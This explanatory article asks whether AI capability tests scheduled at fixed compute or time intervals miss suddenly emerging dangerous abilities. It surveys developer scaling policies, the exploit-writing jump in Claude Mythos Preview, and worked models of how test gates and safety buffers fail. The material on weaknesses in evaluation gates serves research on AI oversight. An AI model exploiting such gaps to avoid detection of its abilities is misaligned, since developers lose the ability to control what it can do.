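# Do AI capability tests at fixed scales miss abilities that appear suddenly?

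## What is a fixed-scale test, and what counts as a sudden capability?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. They run the full set of tests each time the computation used for their models has grown by a set factor, every few months, or before a release. A fixed-scale test is a test run on such a schedule. It acts as a gate when the company uses the result to decide whether to go ahead with training, internal use or public release. The testing interval is the growth in computation, or the time, between one gate and the next. The schedule works if abilities grow slowly compared with that interval, but if an ability can go from absent to strong between two gates, the developer learns of it late or not at all.

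Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, saw a change of this size in early 2026. Its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find security flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. In March they described trying to get the same model to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's commands. Several hundred runs, at a total cost of about $4,000, produced two exploits. In April Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported repeating the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. It produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attributed the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

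Anthropic described a formal version of the test in its system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanies a new model. The model gets five tries at each of 50 groups of browser crashes, or 250 tries in all. A try scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full execution of the attacker's code. If the 181 successes come from those 250 tries, the success rate rose from roughly 1% or less to 72%. But the testers had removed the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines such an attack, and nearly every success used the same two flaws. The number of distinct flaws exploited rose from one, which Opus 4.6 exploited unreliably, to four, a much smaller ratio than 181 to two. Even so, a tester would have called the skill nearly absent in Opus 4.6, and the next model showed it routinely.

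### What a test measures

A model's scale has three components: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). The three components tend to grow together, but they don't have to. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter as many parameters as the earlier model Gopher but used similar training compute (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*).

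Training compute alone is a poor basis for comparing models, because better data and methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Wei and colleagues found that a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. LaMDA and GPT-3, which had more parameters and used more training compute, scored near chance on the same tasks. Developers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to compare models trained by different methods. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a fourfold rise in effective compute was one trigger for full testing. The company has since replaced that version, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

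Developers track a language model's loss during training. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held back from training. It falls so regularly with scale that researchers have fitted simple curves to it across more than seven orders of magnitude. But a gate concerns success at particular tasks, and developers can't tell from a loss forecast alone which tasks the model will be able to do.

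A test examines only one checkpoint of a model, a copy of the network saved at some stage of its training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from that difference, but the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The product's name had not changed, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint too.

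The outcome also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, fine-tuning and tools that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Under the standard set-up, only Mythos Preview reached full code execution. One other model reached it on two flaws, but only inside a proprietary scaffold (software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). A zero at a gate may therefore reflect the test's set-up as much as the model's ability.

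### Where a gain can happen

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) treats an ability as a curve A(s), where s is the quantity that is growing. A(s) is a model's average score, between 0 and 1, on a stated set of tasks under a stated scoring rule. Much confusion about sudden abilities comes from not saying what s is, since it can stand for quite different quantities.

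In most of the early evidence, s is the size of separately trained models. The standard example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give accuracies of 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes the curve for multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million parameters to 13 billion. The two largest models differ about thirteenfold in training compute, and these figures include no model between them, so accuracy could have risen abruptly or steadily across that gap.

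A gain can also come within a single training run, as the number of training steps grows but the network's size stays fixed. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) are the best-known case. They fit their training examples early but answer unseen examples correctly only much later, and then quite abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking. Seeing when the change happened requires testing checkpoints saved during the run.

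A model's capabilities can grow even after its main training is over. Developers fine-tune finished models (train them further on narrower data), connect them to tools and let them use more test-time compute, the computation that a finished model may use on one task. In AISI's network simulation, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. Raising that budget does not change the model's parameters, so a rule that requires a new test only after training compute grows by a set amount will not require one, whatever the extra budget makes possible.

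These sources of change interact. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who abandoned the technique after trying it on a small model would have missed its benefit for a large one.

### What "sudden" can mean

In mathematics, a sudden change is a discontinuity, where a curve jumps from one value to another without passing through those in between. Real networks offer few clear candidates. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes one, a retrieval task that a transformer (the standard design for language models) cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as proof that emergence is not a mirage. The barrier is real, but some kind of step was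 unavoidable because layers come in whole numbers, and an artificial task does not show how often practical abilities behave this way. In Zhao's more cautious account, the curve for every finite model is smooth, but the curves grow steeper with scale and approach a step in the limit of infinite size. A pass mark can also produce a step. If an underlying score rises smoothly with scale and the test records only whether it exceeds the mark, the recorded result flips from 0 to 1 even though nothing special happened in the network at that point.

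A gate can fail without any of this. All it takes is a rise that is steep relative to the testing interval. Suppose that a developer tests at 1 unit of training compute and again at 4, that the model succeeds half the time at 2 units, and that each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success by 81. The curve is perfectly smooth:

| Training compute | Success rate | Scheduled test? |
|---|---|---|
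| 1 | 1.2% | yes |
| 1.4 | 10% | no |
| 2 | 50% | no |
| 2.8 | 90% | no |
| 4 | 98.8% | yes |

The transition width, the factor of compute over which success climbs from 10% to 90%, is 2 in this example, and the model is tested each time compute quadruples. If the testers make 50 attempts at the earlier test, they have about a 54% chance of seeing no successes, in which case they would reasonably let training continue. If the computers run at a constant speed, the model's success rate is then above 50% for two-thirds of the time until the next test. Testing at every 1.4-fold increase in compute would have given warnings at success rates of 10% and 50%. Whether this gain counts as sudden therefore depends as much on the testing schedule as on the network.

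People also call a gain sudden when nobody predicted it, so suddenness in this sense depends on what forecasters expected. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that more scale was enough, since PaLM later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the design changes the GPT-3 team had suggested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes more generally that total loss is predictable before training begins, but that this kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities when they change abruptly.

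A rise in ability is dangerous when it is both steep and unforeseen. A fixed-scale test will catch an unforeseen rise if it is slow, because the ability will still be weak at the next test. If a steep rise is predicted, the developer can manage it by scheduling an extra test at the scale where it is forecast.

The most common term in this literature, "emergent ability", combines suddenness with unpredictability. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". A slow climb from zero would satisfy that definition. But they also write that extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted such abilities, and that scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance. Krakauer and colleagues object to this usage altogether. They write that emergence in physics and biology means that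 a system can come to be described in a new and simpler way at a higher level, which doesn't require an abrupt change.

Researchers also dispute the evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. Havlík (2025) replies in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the debate over metrics misses a real property of complex nonlinear systems. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it rising smoothly. That question matters less for a gate than for the theory, because even a smooth rise can happen between tests, as it does in the table above.

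### How a gate can miss an ability

In the worked example, the developer finds the ability late, and how much that matters depends on what people do with the model in the meantime. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in time for its release decision and restricted access to selected partners. Developers need the same information earlier when deciding about training or internal use, and Anthropic notes that its staff were already using the model extensively in their daily work.

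An ability might also appear after one test and vanish before the next, because later training can lower performance, as it did when instruction fine-tuning made some small models worse. This does little harm if the developer has deleted every intermediate checkpoint and nobody used one. But a clean result at the later test is falsely reassuring if someone has used or stolen a copy of an intermediate checkpoint, or if the ability is still present but hard to elicit.

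More frequent testing would help with both of those problems, but not where no adequate test exists. According to Cheng and colleagues, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, no public benchmark for writing exploits was difficult enough to measure what the model could do. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy. It recorded success in all ten trials of each of 35 security challenges from a benchmark called Cybench, and could not use perfect scores to tell a slightly better model from a far better one. Two harder public benchmarks appeared within weeks, but only after Anthropic's researchers had looked for the skill in real software. The problem is worse for abilities that nobody has thought to look for. Wei and colleagues observe that developers do not train explicitly for many of the tasks that models can do from a few examples, and that the full range of such tasks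 is probably unknown.

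## How do developers and regulators decide when to test?

The idea of testing a model on a schedule during training dates from 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers look for warning signs in weaker models before a large training run, then test the new model at regular points during the run. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues called the underlying difficulty the "unexpected capabilities problem". They argued that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably, and that a developer may fail to notice them both during training and after release. They wanted regulators to require risk assessments that include tests for such abilities. Companies had to decide how far apart to space the tests.

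### The first intervals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. That December, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, according to the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024.

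Within eight months, three companies had picked two, four and six for much the same purpose. In their documents, none of the companies derives its number from measurements of how fast a dangerous ability can grow.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what K times as much training compute would have given the baseline model. A developer using this definition measures performance first, then uses a fitted trend to estimate the equivalent compute. Anthropic planned to do this during pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) with a weighted mix of data sets in areas such as coding and science, and it called the method an open research question. Unlike a count of arithmetic operations, this measure would bring the next test forward if performance rose sharply across the mix. But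 a narrow skill that the mix does not cover could improve greatly and barely change the figure.

Anthropic said it had no comparable measure for improvements made after pretraining, so it counted calendar months instead.

### Safety buffers and the assumption of continuity

In 2023, Anthropic addressed gains between tests by adding a safety buffer. It designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it feared, and aimed for a gap between the two worth a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this gap was wider than the fourfold interval between tests, it left some room even in the worst case. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 6 units of compute and the tests trigger at 1 unit. A model tested just below 1 unit passes. It triggers the next test, just below 4 units, when it would still need about 50% more compute to become dangerous. Anthropic wanted this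 remaining margin so that training could safely continue during the evaluations.

The scheme works only if ability grows roughly continuously. Testers measure ability, but the buffer is measured in compute. To convert one into the other, they need ability to rise gradually enough that tests can detect it at the alarm level. The curve in the previous section's worked example was much steeper, with each doubling of compute multiplying the odds of success by 81. On that curve, a model with a sixth of the compute needed for a 50% success rate would succeed about once in 86,000 attempts. No practical test would detect that, so a sixfold buffer on that task would give no warning.

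A developer can try to avoid this problem by testing for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two danger levels for automated AI research. Anthropic considered both ruled out if a model could not yet complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own. This substitute is safe as long as the easier ability reliably appears well before the dangerous one. Once models can do the easier tasks, the developer has to test for the dangerous ability itself. By February 2026 that had become difficult. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it acknowledged in its public log of policy updates that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more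 subjective assessments than it would like.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind state the assumption behind buffers most openly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They call it approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They defend it with conceptual arguments and with evidence from the history of technology and from past AI progress. Their iterative approach depends on this assumption. If capabilities grow without large jumps, developers can try out safety methods on today's models and discover which ones are failing before the stakes rise much further.

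This assumption has two limits for testers. First, it concerns general capability, and a single skill, such as writing exploits, can improve sharply while the average over many tasks rises slowly. Second, it relates capability to inputs, not calendar time. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, in which case capability could rise gradually per unit of input but still very fast per month.

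In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer would have to justify assuming, for example, that it has thought of all the important threats, that its test tasks track the danger, and that its testers have brought out what the model can do. A developer that uses today's tests to make claims about future models would also have to defend its forecast, including the assumption that detectable precursor abilities will appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They would have regulators halt development in such cases, just as if a test had shown unacceptable danger. The sixfold buffer would have been hard to sustain under that rule.

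By October 2024, Anthropic had already found that it could not establish the sixfold buffer in every domain. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to show that margin. Its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In the next version of the policy, it dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal forecasts instead. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

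### The dispute over width

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected that a fourfold interval between tests may be too wide. It gave the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged within a fivefold rise in compute. With a fourfold interval, at least one test would fall during such a change, but usually only one, and it might come near the end. With DeepMind's sixfold interval, there might be none.

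The example shows that a broad and important ability can arrive within about one testing interval, so anyone who defends a fixed fourfold step should have to justify it. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because in-context learning is a basic skill that language models acquire early in training, whereas planning a cyberattack combines many skills that may mature at different times. We also can't infer much from one example about how often changes are that steep or steeper.

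The case for wider intervals rests mainly on the quality of the tests, because running flawed tests more often does not make them more reliable. In the 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the fourfold step but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. According to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic had found that the three-month interval led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. According to the review of the first year, Anthropic had finished its most recent round of evaluations at the time three days past the three-month limit, because the teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation. Some of the evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

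Full testing also takes time. In version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month of a model reaching the fourfold mark. Before then, it used less demanding preliminary checks to decide whether a full assessment was necessary. For a full assessment, it had to map the likely threats, test for the skills they require, and estimate what a realistic attacker could get out of the model with fine-tuning and expert prompting. A developer that repeated all this at every twofold rise would either spend far more on testing or do each round less well.

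The acceptable interval between tests also depends on how far the model is from the danger level. A long interval carries little risk if the model fails at the first steps of a task, but even a short one may be too long if the model almost passes. Anthropic allowed for this in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy. If a model was just below a danger level, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise until stronger safeguards were in place. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a level, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Such rules use testing effort better than a single fixed interval, but they require testers to recognise when a model is close to a danger level, which can be hard if its abilities rise steeply.

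### From compute to dates and releases

Since 2025 the companies have largely stopped using fixed increases in compute to decide when to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability. Changes in how people can use an existing model may also require a new assessment, for instance if OpenAI publishes its weights (its parameters) or lets customers fine-tune it. OpenAI explained that it was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. Tests scheduled by training compute would miss such gains. OpenAI responded by running automated tests on every covered model and adding slower investigations with human experts where necessary.

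OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have safeguards against misuse before it is deployed, so a test before release can come in time. At the Critical level, safeguards are required while the model is still in development, and a test before release may come months too late. OpenAI therefore committed to testing a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models gave reason to expect a severe risk at that stage. The timing of tests for the most dangerous abilities thus depends on forecasts, which are most likely to fail when a gain is sudden.

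Google DeepMind removed its sixfold compute interval in February 2025. Under the revised framework, the company evaluates its most powerful models regularly, and also evaluates any model that might represent an exceptional increase in capability. It kept a buffer in the form of an alert threshold, a score indicating that a model may reach a danger level before the next round of tests. It did not restore the interval when it revised the framework again in September 2025.

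Anthropic kept its fourfold step until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Version 3.4, which appears to still be the latest, has no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models it has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

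Much of what a Risk Report covers is already in use when the report is published. If Anthropic decides to use a model internally between two reports, the next report considers whether that decision was reasonable. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model, and its August 2026 report describes a separate review before internal deployment. The consequences of a bad result have also changed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The chief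 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessed risks are acceptable.

GovAI also notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. European regulators use training compute mainly to decide which models the rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing this single threshold does not start a series of tests at fixed multiples of compute. To schedule tests, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that they may use to show compliance with the Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout its life. They may define these points by time, training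 compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to run the model, or the tools it can use, and they must describe and justify their choice.

The Code thus allows developers to test at compute intervals but does not require it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework's examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed, neither of which is a numerical threshold. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the risk documentation for its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

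California's law is mostly about disclosure. Developers publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, the largest developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Time | Other occasions for testing or review |
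|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months | |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2× | no fixed period | major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4× | 6 months of post-training gains | at the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | none | "regularly" | possible exceptional increase in capability |
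| OpenAI, April 2025 | none | none | before covered deployments; a checkpoint in development if forecasts justify it |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | optional; no number | six-monthly updates for the most capable models, with exceptions | before market release; trigger points chosen by the developer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | none | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | significantly more capable release; significantly riskier internal model |

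### What the newer schedules depend on

The same calendar interval can cover different amounts of growth in effective compute. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, it rises threefold in six months, less than the old fourfold step. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. A half-yearly report would then cover more growth than any of the original intervals allowed, at a time when AI was speeding up its own development.

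The event-based triggers are meant to cover such cases, but most require someone to have noticed the gain already. Anthropic's 30-day period for an internal model starts when the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers minor updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which the company can know only after some kind of test. A fixed compute interval was crude, but it required a test even when nobody suspected a gain. The newer rules rely more on routine automated tests or ordinary use to reveal a sudden gain between formal assessments.

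Both companies changed course again in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy already allowed it to pause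 at any time, regardless of the reporting schedule.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. An ability that appears early in the research stage could therefore go without a formal review until the model is ready for internal use. During that time, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to limit what a model can reach, whether or not anyone has measured what it can do.

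## How sudden must a gain be to pass between two tests?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind once scheduled tests at roughly twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases in effective compute, respectively. Whether an ability can become strong between two such tests depends on how steeply success rises with compute and how weak an ability the earlier test can detect. This section uses a simple model to show how these two factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative and come from assumed curves, not measurements of any dangerous ability.

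### From one gate to the next

Researchers often describe success on a task with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used it to relate success to the logarithm of training compute, a scale on which every doubling is a step of the same length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar curve to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. In its simplest form, the curve is

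ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln C

where p is the success rate, C is compute, a sets where the climb happens and b sets how steep it is. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a success rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The equation makes the odds proportional to C^b. If compute grows by a factor r, the odds grow by a factor r^b, whatever the starting point.

The transition width w determines b. The odds are 1/9 at 10% success and 9 at 90%, which is 81 times as high. So w^b = 81, and b = ln 81 / ln w.

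Suppose that the transition width is 5 and that the model succeeded 1% of the time at the last gate. Then b = 4.394 / 1.609 = 2.73. To find the success rate at the next gate, multiply the starting odds by r^b, then convert back with p = odds / (1 + odds):

| Interval (r) | Growth in odds (r^2.73) | Odds at the next gate | Success at the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 0.067 | 6% |
| 4× | 44 | 0.445 | 31% |
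| 6× | 133 | 1.35 | 57% |

With a twofold interval, the testers find an ability that is still weak. With a sixfold interval, they find one that works more often than not. The same steps give these results for narrower and wider transitions, again starting from 1%:

| Transition width | b | Success after 2× | After 4× | After 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.34 | 45% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 6% | 31% | 57% |
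| 25 | 1.37 | 2.5% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

As a rough rule, an ability can go from rarely working to working half the time between two tests only if its transition is narrower than the interval between them. A rise from 1% to 50% success is a 99-fold increase in the odds, which requires a transition width of at most 1.9 for a twofold interval, 3.8 for a fourfold one and 5.5 for a sixfold one.

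With a width of 5 and a fourfold interval, success rises most when it starts at 13% and ends at 87%. But testers would almost certainly notice a 13% success rate in 100 trials, so the smaller rise from 1% is more dangerous. Whether a rise falls between two gates also depends on chance. If a fivefold transition is equally likely to begin at any point on the logarithmic scale, gates spaced sixfold apart have about a 10% chance of missing the whole rise from 10% to 90%. For a twofold transition and gates spaced fourfold apart, the chance is 50%.

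A different curve can give a much worse result. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider answers in which the model must get every token right. If the error per token falls as a power of compute, accuracy follows a Gompertz curve, which leaves the floor faster than a logistic curve and approaches the ceiling more slowly. With the same width of 5 and the same 1% start, success reaches 30%, 72% and 86% at the three gates. A developer who assumed a logistic curve and expected 31% at the fourfold gate could therefore find 72%. This comparison borrows only the shape of the curve. They keep the exponent in their power law below 1, which makes every transition at least 22-fold wide, so some other mechanism would have to produce a fivefold one.

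### What a run of failures can rule out

Testers have to estimate the true success rate at a gate from the number of trials that succeed. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 100 independent trials all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The developer in the example above could therefore record a zero for an ability that is about to reach 31%.

If a model fails all n trials, testers can bound its success rate p by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the rate at which that many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance. The bound is generally close to 3/n. For 100 trials it is 2.95%, so 100 failures show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. If the rate was just below that bound, the fivefold transition would raise it to 17%, 57% or 80% at the three gates.

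Many realistic tests allow far fewer trials. AISI, for example, gave each model ten attempts at its simulated network attack. Ten failures would have left an upper bound of 26% on a model's success rate. Starting from 26%, a fivefold transition would bring the success rate to 94% after a fourfold rise in compute.

Running more trials lets testers detect an ability earlier, but it helps least with the steepest gains, for which developers most need the warning. Near the bottom of a logistic curve, the success rate is almost proportional to C^b, so testers who run ten times as many trials can detect the ability at 10^(1/b) times less compute. That is 11 times less for a transition width of 100, but only 2.3 times less for a width of 5 and 1.4 times less for a width of 2.

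The next table shows how many consecutive failures a developer needs to be 95% confident that the success rate will stay below 10% until a gate at four times the compute. It also gives the longest interval that 100 consecutive failures would justify by the same standard.

| Transition width | Failures needed for a 4× interval | Longest interval after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 177,000 | 1.2× |
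| 5 | 1,200 | 1.6× |
| 25 | 180 | 2.6× |
| 100 | 103 | 3.9× |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the tasks represent the danger well. A thousand attempts at ten tasks provide a lot of evidence about performance on those tasks, but little about performance on other tasks.

They also assume that the curve has a lower tail. If a model lacks some necessary skill, its success rate may be exactly zero until it learns that skill. Running 10,000 attempts would then give no more warning than running 100. Benchmark data do not show whether the curve has a tail. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to an estimate of each model's general capability. They tried an S-shaped curve, which has a tail, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which does not. Both predicted data left out of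 the fit about equally well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* leaves the earliest, low-compute stage out of its fits because they are more stable without it. The evidence is therefore weakest at the bottom of the curve, where an early warning would have to appear.

A score finer than pass or fail can sometimes reveal progress when testers count no successes. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks the probability that models of six sizes assigned to the right answers on eight tasks. The logarithm of that probability passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%, and accuracy at that earlier point was typically between 0% and 15%. But this method needs a known right answer, so it is hard to apply to cyberattacks, which can succeed in many ways.

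### What late detection costs

If an ability lasts, a sensitive test will find it at the next scheduled test, so the delay is at most one interval plus the time that testing takes. The harm depends on what happens in the meantime. Staff may give the model access to the company's code and computers. Someone may steal a copy of its weights, which finding the ability later can't undo. The developer may also keep training the model and strengthen an ability it doesn't know about.

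Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, but says it is important that models do not accidentally reach a dangerous level of capability before stronger safeguards are in place. By that standard, a test that detects a dangerous ability late has failed, even if nobody has misused the model.

The delay can be long in calendar time. If compute quadruples between tests and computing speed is constant, two-thirds of the time between them comes after compute has doubled. In the example with a transition width of 5, the success rate passes 10% when compute has grown 2.4-fold, with about 53% of the time between the two tests remaining.

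A developer might plan to test more often once progress speeds up. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not explaining what its safety buffer is or what determines how often the tests run. Such a plan also works only if the developer notices the faster pace in time. In simulations with moderate noise, a method used by Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. A company that tests every six months and waits for this method to detect the change could spend half the interval between tests at the faster pace before reacting.

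Some abilities fade during training, and if one fades before the next test, the developer may never find it. Suppose an ability lasts only while compute doubles, and the developer tests each time compute quadruples. If the ability is equally likely to appear at any point on a logarithmic scale of compute, the tests will miss it half the time.

### When the tests themselves are weak

The calculations so far assume that a model passes a test whenever it has the ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study what happens when tests miss abilities. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and assume that evaluators can order their tests along it. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is how well the tests cover that level of danger. The evaluators estimate the model's level as the highest level that any test detects.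 Tests aimed above the model's true level never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the tests have an e^(−kd) chance of not having detected the crossing by the time the model is d units past the danger threshold. The estimate trails the true level by about 1/k on average. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other, on an illustrative scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The results match rates of 2 and 0.5. The better tests detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 units of AI progress, and the weaker ones after 1.5, if they detect it at all. The weaker tests have just under a 10% chance of missing it over the whole scale.

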